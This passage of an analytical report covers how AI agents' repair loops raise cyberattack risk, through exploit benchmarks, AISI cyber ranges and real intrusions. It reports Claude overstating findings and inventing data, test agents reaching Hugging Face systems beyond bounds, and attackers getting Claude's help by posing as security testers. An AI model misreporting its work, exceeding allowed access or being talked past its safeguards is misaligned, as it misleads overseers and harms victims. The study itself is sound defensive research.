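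He and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds from 1 to 20. Success on CyBench rose until about 13 rounds with Gemini 3 Pro and about 17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then levelled off. In most of the coding experiments, the gains faded after two or three rounds. The difference is smaller than it looks. Each round in those experiments produced a whole program, while a round in Co-RedTeam carries out one step of a plan, so 13 rounds may add up to one complete exploit.

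### What each new draft adds

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, counted complete drafts, which makes their results easier to compare with those from ordinary coding. Their system, A1, gives a model the code of a smart contract and tools for examining it. The model writes an exploit, and A1 executes it on a copy of the blockchain from the time of the original attack. If the exploit makes no money, the model receives a record of the execution and the reason it failed, and can try again. Each run allows up to five drafts.

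The researchers tested six models on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025, with two runs per model and contract. The second draft raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the next three added 3.7, 5.1 and 2.8 points. OpenAI's o3-pro gained the most, rising from 13.9% with one draft to 54.2% with five. Its 72 runs went as follows:

| Draft | Runs still without an exploit | Successes with this draft | Success rate |
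|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 10 | 14% |
| 2 | 62 | 17 | 27% |
| 3 | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| 4 | 39 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 6% |

The second draft succeeded about twice as often as the first, even though the first had already solved some of the easiest cases. Having harder cases left can only lower the success rate, so the failed draft and its feedback probably helped, although the numbers are small enough that chance may have contributed. The later decline resembles the one in the coding experiments and could likewise be due to harder remaining cases or to drafts that got worse.

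Each model had two runs per contract, so the published tables also allow a comparison that Gervais and Zhou did not make. With the budget fixed at two drafts per contract, the table below compares two fresh first drafts with one first draft and one repair.

| Model | Two fresh drafts | One draft and one repair |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 15.3% |
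| Qwen3 MoE | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6% | 8.3% |

Repair never scored lower, but it scored much higher only with o3-pro. One contract equals 2.8 points in the middle column, so the other differences could easily be chance. Accounting for tokens would not remove the advantage with o3-pro, because the model's second draft needed a longer prompt but less new text. At the prices Gervais and Zhou list, that draft cost about $0.86, compared with $1.08 for the first. The strongest model gained the most from repair here, as GPT-4 did on hard programming problems in 2023.

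Restarting still helped somewhat after the gains from repairs faded. With five drafts per run, o3-pro exploited 18 of the 36 contracts in its first run, and a second run brought the total to 23.

Most of these attacks were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have remembered some of them. The success rates also depend heavily on which contracts are tested. In *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 67.3% of a set of simple contracts but only 4 of 38 contracts from real incidents. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents six hours each on 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 runs produced a profitable exploit. The best agent had scored 61.1% on EVMBench's own, more curated tasks. Feedback on a failed attack is little use to an agent with no workable attack to repair, and these agents spent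 most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failures.

The CyberChainBench score was 43.7%, also on real attacks, so the other study's result of zero is not a general limit. The two studies used different incidents, agents and tools, and their results do not show which of these caused the difference.

Some researchers instead measure progress by how much money models can take from smart contracts in simulation. Anthropic estimated that this amount had roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year for the models it tested. The amount taken is a poor measure of how often a loop succeeds, because a few contracts hold most of the money. In A1's tests, one contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million total.

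### Turning known flaws into working exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws in widely used software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In each test, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to write an exploit that could run code without permission.

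A run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the flag and a reviewing agent found that it had used the intended flaw. The researchers switched off standard defences in the software. They also had access to versions of the commercial models without the filters that normally block such requests.

| Model | Successes | Calls to the model per successful run | Minutes per successful run | Cost per success |
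|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 225 | 55 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 257 | 50 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 220 | 51 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 102 | 18 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 170 | 51 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 102 | 22 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 149 | 63 | $1,435 |

The cost per success, calculated from the paper's estimates, includes the runs that failed. For GPT-5.5, the average run cost $34.55, so

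898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259

The successful runs cost only $22.99 each on average, and about 91% of the money went on failures.

This figure excludes the staff and equipment costs of a real attack. It also excludes the cost of finding the flaw, because the agent started with a description of it and an input that triggers it. The figure assumes that the target has no standard defences. However, an attacker could spend less by starting with the most promising of the 898 flaws instead of trying them all.

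The benchmark's definition of success is also stricter than an attacker's. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 of those runs it exploited a flaw other than the intended one. The benchmark excludes these runs because it tests whether the agent can exploit a particular flaw, but they still gave the agent unauthorised access. Counting them lowers the cost to about $148 per break-in.

The number of calls is a poor measure of how many repairs a run contained, because one call may read a source file, another may inspect the running program, and a third may change one line of a draft. Elapsed time has the same problem and also depends on how fast the model responds. Wang and colleagues did not publish a count of failed drafts and revisions, so "257 calls" describes the length of the whole search. A1's figure of five drafts is a better measure of repair, even though it comes from a smaller study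 with older models.

### Six hours instead of two

Many of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time. GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues therefore gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 had roughly 15 successes within the first half hour and made almost no further progress. Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after two hours, with no clear levelling off.

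Both models ran in Claude Code and could see the results of their actions, so access to a loop was not enough to keep Opus 4.6 improving. Mythos Preview may have made better use of its failures, or it may have been able to solve more of the hard cases, which take longer. Cumulative curves cannot separate these explanations. To do so, Wang and colleagues would have needed to also test Mythos Preview with the same six hours split into several shorter, independent runs.

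Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often classified a flaw as impossible to exploit and stopped before the time limit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per flaw and had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6. Some of the flaws the models abandoned may have been impossible to exploit, because the benchmark does not have a known working exploit for every flaw.

### Defences and safety filters

The researchers then switched the standard defences back on and tested each agent again on the flaws it had exploited. These defences include randomising where a program keeps its code and data in memory, and isolating parts of the program from one another.

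| Model | Successes without defences | Successes with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| The other four models together | 38 | 0 |

Across all seven models, the defences stopped 81% of the exploits. They stopped every exploit from the weaker models, but Mythos Preview still succeeded in more than a quarter of its cases. GPT-5.5's original cost works out to about $1,480 for each of its 21 remaining successes, excluding the cost of the second round of tests.

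Safety filters had an even larger effect. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt. In 88.2% of cases, they did so before the agent had used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 tool calls and was still gathering information when the filters stopped it.

A long loop gives a filter many chances to block a call. If a filter blocks 2% of an agent's calls, each independently of the others, a run of 257 calls has a 0.6% chance of finishing without a block. Real calls are not independent, since an agent whose first 50 calls look harmless may go on looking harmless.

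The test used only the default prompt, so it does not show how well the filters would work against someone trying to evade them. Filters on a company's servers also do not cover models that people download and run themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber tasks, and later measured a smaller gap. It warned that the smaller gap did not show whether downloadable models would also match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

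### Attacks with many steps

Breaking into one program is often only part of an attack, so AISI built two simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether agents can carry out longer attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

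AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first completion of the whole range, in April 2026. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

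Retrying individual steps helps here for the same reason it helps in solutions made of parts. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each of 32 steps right has about a 0.08% chance of finishing with one try per step, but a 77% chance if it can notice failures and try each step up to three times. The calculation assumes that a failed try does no lasting harm, which was close to true in AISI's ranges because they had no active defenders and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

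On a monitored network, each failed attempt might alert someone. If one failed step in ten triggered an alert that ended the attack, the same agent would have about a 40% chance of finishing instead of 77%. AISI says its results therefore do not show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI plans to add active defences to later ranges.

### How the token budget changes the result

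The ranges also show that a low token limit can hide what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even for the model that later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

Shorter tasks show a more gradual effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular published in March 2026, found that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. Even so, the average run with the 50-million-token limit cost only around $10.

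McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Mythos Preview did so with a high average number of steps completed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, probably did so because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

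The token budget affects estimates of both what models can do and how fast they are improving. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

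AISI and Irregular found that as they raised the token limit, the cost per success first fell and then rose, as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, the short runs would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. Twenty-five short runs would use as many tokens as one long run, and if their chances of success were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time.

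However, repeated short runs would all fail on a task like "The Last Ones", because none would last long enough to finish it. Whether one long run or many short ones would work better therefore depends on whether the task needs a long chain of work or a lucky start.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, though not on cyber tasks. They counted the ten runs as a success if any one of them succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands much as they do in an attack, the ten runs solved 72.0% of the tasks and the single run 65.7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, the figures were 70.1% and 67.3%. The shorter runs overtook the long one only near the largest budgets, when each had enough tokens to make progress. Their advantage was also smaller for newer models, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long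 run on Terminal-Bench.

Another part of the experiment tested the effect of telling the model whether each answer was correct. The model could submit repeatedly. In one version it received a verdict each time, and in the other it received only a neutral acknowledgement. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submissions raised success by 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents could run code in both versions, so they still had plenty of feedback without verdicts. AISI's cyber agents always learned whether they had succeeded, and nobody has published the same comparison for them.

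Most of these tests understate what a determined user could get from the same model. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per flaw, the same general instructions and no specialised security tools. Together, their models succeeded on 239 flaws, including those solved in six-hour runs, compared with 157 for the best model in two hours. In the two-hour tests, GPT-5.5 solved 26 flaws that no other model did. An attacker with access to several models could try them all on the same flaw and keep whatever worked, because checking each result takes little effort.

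### Models released later in 2026

Newer models have beaten many of these scores. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far an agent gets in exploiting 41 flaws in V8. When the benchmark appeared, The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview reached the highest of five levels on 21 flaws, with occasional hints from people, and GPT-5.5 reached it on 2. By September, OpenAI had announced a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

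The large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is a reason not to rely on any one test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the objection that the two models were level on a range of other cyber benchmarks. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 had fewer successes than Mythos Preview overall but almost twice as many on the Linux kernel (22 to 12).

Harder tests still leave room for improvement. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the agent may have to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

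| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both models could act, see the result and try again, so having a loop does not explain the improvement. The newer model may plan better attacks, diagnose failures better or make fewer mistakes to begin with, and overall success rates do not show how much each contributed. Repeating the Co-RedTeam test with GPT-6 Astra would show whether a stronger model depends less on execution feedback or benefits more from it.

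## Reports of self-correcting attack tools in real intrusions

Investigators of real attacks can rarely calculate a success rate, because they see only the attacks that left evidence they can access, and many attempts go unnoticed, whether they fail or succeed. They can still often establish that an attacker used a model, how fast the attack moved and what traces it left. Laboratory tests, by contrast, count every run, including the failures. ExploitGym, for example, gave every agent the same 898 flaws.

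Each investigator also sees a different part of the activity. A company that runs a model can read its own customers' requests, but not the requests they send to other companies' models. Incident-response teams mostly study breaches that victims have discovered. Some of the most detailed accounts exist only because an attacker left a server open to the internet, so they describe careless attackers better than careful ones.

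Sometimes the style of the code is the only sign that attackers used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google's analysts had high confidence that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. Such traces can't show whether the model wrote a working exploit on its first try or after dozens of failures.

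The same report contains more direct evidence of repetition. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. But the prompts covered many different flaws, so their number does not measure how often the group revised any one exploit.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the broadest sample, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Four in five accounts used Claude Code, so most had a repair loop available. They seem to have used it more to prepare attacks than to adapt to a live target.

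The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so these percentages do not apply to all misuse of Claude. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain part of that increase.

### An espionage campaign with human approval

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. The attackers persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

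The attackers' software divided the work into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. Claude examined the targets, wrote attack code, ran it and used the responses to judge whether it had worked. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting a live attack, using stolen passwords and selecting which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and required two to ten minutes of a person's time.

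Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. This figure measures how the attackers divided the labour, not how many attacks worked. The report does not give the number of failed attempts within each break-in.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

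A login attempt shows whether a password works, but no simple test shows whether a stolen document matters. For judgements of that kind, the loop had only the model's own assessment, which was also the weakest form of feedback in the coding experiments. The campaign used models from 2025, so its rate of false claims may not apply to newer ones.

Guru and colleagues later compared this group with the other accounts in their sample. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers concluded that the group stood out because its software let Claude link the stages of an attack and adapt to unexpected systems. That software also provided memory, tools and parallel work. He and colleagues tested Co-RedTeam without feedback, but nobody did the same for this campaign, so it is unclear how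 much its success depended on the repair loop.

### Attackers who test before they strike

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers' repair loops more clearly. The report, published in September, covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases and that they "aren't typical misuse".

In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The security products served as the verifier. As with any test suite, passing did not guarantee success, because a victim might have had defences the group had not tested against.

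Anthropic warns that attackers could, "at least in theory", get around detection faster than defenders can update it. It does not report how many rebuilds the malware needed or how long each version stayed hidden. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole large amounts of data. The loop helped keep its malware hidden, but the group got in mainly by tricking people into granting access to their accounts.

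The second case concerns a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. Its agents looked for flaws in network equipment, wrote exploits for them, tested the exploits on copies of the equipment in the group's laboratory and revised them until they worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

This closely resembles the loop in the laboratory tests, including the freedom to fail without alerting anyone. However, "possible" is an important qualification, and there is no count of the ideas that failed. The number of exploits also does not show how many victims there were. The group targeted about 50 organisations and gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords.

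### A campaign built in under six hours

Also in September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, a report on attackers' use of AI. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a case in the report from the second quarter of the year. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. Using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, the attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details from other organisations.

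Google's analysts wrote that the agents performed "real-time troubleshooting" without manual intervention, so something evidently went wrong during the campaign and the agents dealt with it. The phrase could mean that they fixed one trivial error or that they rewrote most of the software. The six hours show that the attack was fast, but not how much time the loop saved, because there is no estimate of how long the same attacker would have needed without AI.

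The same report said that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. It described gradual development, with attackers refining their exploits in controlled environments and beginning to combine several stages.

More is known about a similar campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. GreyNoise, a company that studies attacks with its own network of sensors, reconstructed most of it from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, ran hundreds of agents using OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one.

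The attacker started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim 3 hours and 55 minutes later. In between, the agents compared vulnerable and patched versions of PaperCut, wrote and tested exploits, improved their scanning tool several times and built a practice network. At one point the system asked the attacker for permission to continue, so a person was still involved. The next day, the system automatically found and fixed a bug that appeared during the campaign.

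Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation of the attacker's files, found traces of software that sorted failures by type and tried again. These traces are weaker evidence than the automatic fix, because ordinary programs can also retry after a failure, such as a dropped connection, without a language model.

The best-known figure from the campaign is that the attacker broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By then the exploit already worked, and the agents were using it on many targets at once. That speed came from running in parallel, whereas any benefit from repair came mostly in the four hours before the first break-in. GreyNoise counted how far the attacker got:

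| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 440 |
| Attacker also collected login details | 280 |
| Attacker also obtained deeper system secrets | 147 |
| Attacker gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 |

The 440 systems belonged to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker gained full control in only 3% of the cases, but the rest cannot all be counted as failures because the attacker did not try to go further with every victim. The 440 break-ins also cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because an early list contained 1,005 possible targets and the attacker changed it several times afterwards.

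The agents also broke the attacker's rule to avoid 28 countries. GreyNoise's table includes 20 systems in eight of those countries, with nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise could not explain this. The agents may have ignored the rule, or the database they used to look up each target's country may have been wrong. In either case, the exploit passed its technical test on targets the attacker did not want.

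### From a new patch to an attack without a human

On 17 November 2026, Google reported a fully autonomous system, about two months after saying it had seen none. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes exploit_agent, a set of agents that Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The agents compared popular web software before and after a security patch, looked for the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate both the search for a flaw and its exploitation without human involvement.

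A patch gives an attacker a large head start because the software's maker has already found the flaw and changed the code around it. The attacker then targets websites that have not yet installed the patch. exploit_agent therefore did not show that an agent could find unknown flaws on its own, and its task resembled those in ExploitGym in this respect.

The server also contained data stolen from victims, which suggests that the operator had carried out real attacks. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not establish that any exploit from the system had caused the thefts. The same server held password-guessing tools, which the operator could have used to obtain the data instead. Google also did not say how many organisations the attacks had affected. A note in the system's settings called it a "pilot".

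Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes a stronger statement from Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google. Vanderlee called the system the first example Google had identified of an attacker using models to automate every step "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". That could mean the system was meant to gain access or that it did, so the statement does not show whether the exploits worked.

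Compared with the PaperCut campaign, exploit_agent is better evidence of autonomy but weaker evidence of self-correction. The three news accounts describe how it wrote and launched an exploit, but not what it did when one failed. It might have revised the exploit or moved on to another website. Vanderlee said that agents now "troubleshoot errors", but the remark was about recent attacks in general, including the PaperCut campaign.

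Google's investigators had been much more cautious in March. Mandiant, the company's incident-response unit, wrote then that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The change over eight months probably reflects a real increase in such attacks, since GreyNoise and Anthropic also reported new cases. But investigators were also looking harder for signs of AI by then, and Google sells security products that use AI to counter these threats.

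Agents of this kind make many calls to a model, and some attackers make other people pay for those calls. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' access to AI. In some cases, the charges passed $100,000 in a day. Anthropic describes an activist who ran attacks for a month entirely on stolen access. An attacker with stolen access can afford a much longer loop than the costs measured in ExploitGym would suggest. However, thieves also resell this access, so the bills do not show how much of the computation went into attacks.

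### An agent that kept changing targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a rare detailed account of a failed attack from May. A Chinese-speaking attacker had connected a DeepSeek model to an agent that could search for targets, download public exploits and launch them. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task.

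The agent first found 84 installations of one product and tried a public exploit on the one that appeared vulnerable. The exploit failed because the target's settings did not allow it. The agent then judged that the product was not worth more effort, compared ten types of software and chose a more widely used one. It found three systems running a vulnerable version of that software. One had the kind of web form the exploit needed, but all the forms there required a login. The agent searched at least 50 more systems without finding a suitable target, and the recovered record ends there.

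The agent correctly identified why each attempt had failed, but it responded by choosing a new target instead of repairing the exploit, which is closer to resampling than to self-debugging. This was a reasonable choice, because the obstacle was in the target's settings, which the agent couldn't change, and not in the exploit's code.

None of the autonomous attacks fully compromised a target. The same attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. However, the manual attacks used different flaws against different products, so the results are not a direct comparison between a person and an agent. Unit 42 also found signs that the attacker might have used Codex while developing exploits for the manual attacks.

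Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks failed by a narrow margin and that targets with weaker settings would have been at risk. The agent contacted too few installations to rule this out. It had found roughly 25,000 installations of the second product in China and contacted about 40 of them. If 1% of the installations (about 250) had been vulnerable and the agent had chosen at random, there would still have been a 67% chance that all 40 attempts failed. This only shows that a 1% rate is possible. The record contains no successful attack from which to estimate the real rate.

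The agent also exposed its operator when it responded to a command by sharing files from the attacker's main folder instead of a separate one. This put access keys, target lists and records of the attacks on the open internet. The agent had carried out the command, but nothing in the loop checked what else it was sharing. Unit 42 could reconstruct the campaign in such detail only because of this mistake.

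In February 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described a human attacker who used AI and left well-defended systems for "softer targets". AWS concluded that AI had made the attacker more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, but not more skilled. The attacker still broke into several organisations, so a tool that gives up easily can do harm when there are many targets.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. The same group had attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating a method that had worked once, but Anthropic does not say how many of those attacks succeeded.

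The fullest count of individual actions comes from an accident, not a criminal campaign. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives a total of about 17,600 recorded actions over five days, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed.

### Broken exploits and noisy tools

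Many AI-written exploits don't work. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches for two security flaws. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for these flaws then appeared online and that none worked. Google's analysts complained about the many model-written exploits that "are claimed to work but don't".

A repair loop with a good test should have rejected these programs, so whoever wrote them probably either did not run them properly or trusted a model's claim that they worked. The programs are therefore better evidence about single generations and weak checks than about complete repair loops. Defenders still had to take the time to test each one to find out whether it was dangerous. The report does not give the number of working exploits that appeared alongside them, so the failures cannot be used to calculate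 a success rate.

Tools that do work can be easy to notice. Google's analysts say that current ones "trade stealth for velocity", because they produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. They include free tools that attackers have adopted from professional security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors since at least August. According to Help Net Security, such tools can exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on the target's responses.

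Each failed attempt on a live target gives its owner another chance to notice the attack, a risk that AISI's simulated networks did not include. Attackers can reduce this risk by practising on their own copies first, as the PaperCut attacker and the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report did. However, a copy cannot reproduce every setting on a real system, and such settings stopped the DeepSeek agent.

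Google's remark also applies only to the tools its analysts found. Noisy tools are easier to find, so attackers' agents as a group are probably stealthier than the known ones. Google expects attacks to become stealthier as the tools and the models behind them improve.

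## Why the repair loop raises the risk from attack tools, and the objections

Incident reports show that attackers use repair loops, but rarely how much the loops contribute. The case that they raise the risk has to combine those reports with the laboratory results. It has four premises:

1. Attackers can often test an exploit on a copy of the target and get a clear signal when it works.
2. A repair loop gains most from this kind of signal.
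3. The loop does debugging that would otherwise take a skilled operator.
4. It lowers the cost and time of each success, and a finished exploit can work on many targets.

If all four claims hold, more people can attack more systems. The evidence is strongest for the claim about testing on copies and weakest for the claim that the repair loop replaces skill.

### A copy and a clear signal

In the laboratory tests, an exploit counted as working if it captured a flag or made a profit. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes a more general check, which is to run the exploit and see whether it allows something the software should forbid. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, point out that such checks usually take few resources and give unambiguous results, so an agent can keep revising an exploit until it passes.

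Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, relied on the same property when it used agents to find flaws in its own code. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that memory errors are especially easy to confirm because a detection tool either reports one or doesn't. If it doesn't, the software prompts the agent to keep working. Fewer than 15 reports were false alarms, mostly because the agent had first changed some condition, for example by turning on a setting meant for testing.

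Anyone can download Firefox, so an attacker can practise on the same program that victims run. Mozilla's code changes are also public, so attackers can see security fixes before users receive them. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes tests in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian summary of the research. Every time, the model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of spending.

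This premise has good support for widely distributed programs, which an attacker can download, but much less for custom ones. An attacker can't download a bank's internal systems or know every setting on a company's network.

### What the loop adds to the signal

There is strong evidence that a clear signal matters. Removing execution results cut Co-RedTeam's success on CyBench from 59.1% to 17.5%. In the coding experiments, outside results helped, but the models' own judgement often did harm.

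However, a clear signal of success also makes fresh attempts more useful, and there is little evidence that repair beats them in cyberattacks. In the two-draft comparison calculated from A1's smart-contract results, repair clearly beat fresh attempts with only one of six models.

An attacker may not care whether repair or resampling works better, since a reliable check lets them try both and keep whatever succeeds. Even if repair were no better than resampling, attempts that take few resources, combined with a good check, would still raise the risk. The argument would then be about automated search in general rather than self-debugging in particular.

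### How much skill the loop replaces

The 832 accounts Anthropic banned provide some indirect evidence. Guru and colleagues found that an operator's technical skill correlated only 0.28 with the rest of the account's risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that a model can supply skill the operator lacks. But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether its attacks worked, and the sample leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch.

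Anthropic also tested a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model combined two known flaws into one exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, for $20.40. Such work may therefore need little of an expert's time. But the people who helped the model worked at an AI company with a security research team, and a beginner might not have known how to direct it or when to step in.

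A direct test would give beginners the same attack tool with and without execution feedback. None of these studies did that. Operators also need skill for things the loop does not check. For example, one attacker's DeepSeek agent published its own access keys.

### Cost, time and the number of targets

An attacker pays to develop an exploit once and can then use it repeatedly. If development costs D, the exploit works on V victims, and the remaining cost per victim is c, then

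cost per victim = D/V + c

Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 for an exploit that a repair loop can produce for $1,000. If the exploit is used on 440 victims, the number of systems in the PaperCut campaign, development costs $227 per victim with the expert and about $2 with the loop. With only five victims, it costs $20,000 per victim with the expert and $200 with the loop. Even an expensive exploit can pay for itself if the software is popular enough, so cheaper development may make the most difference for less common programs, which attackers used to ignore because too few people used them.

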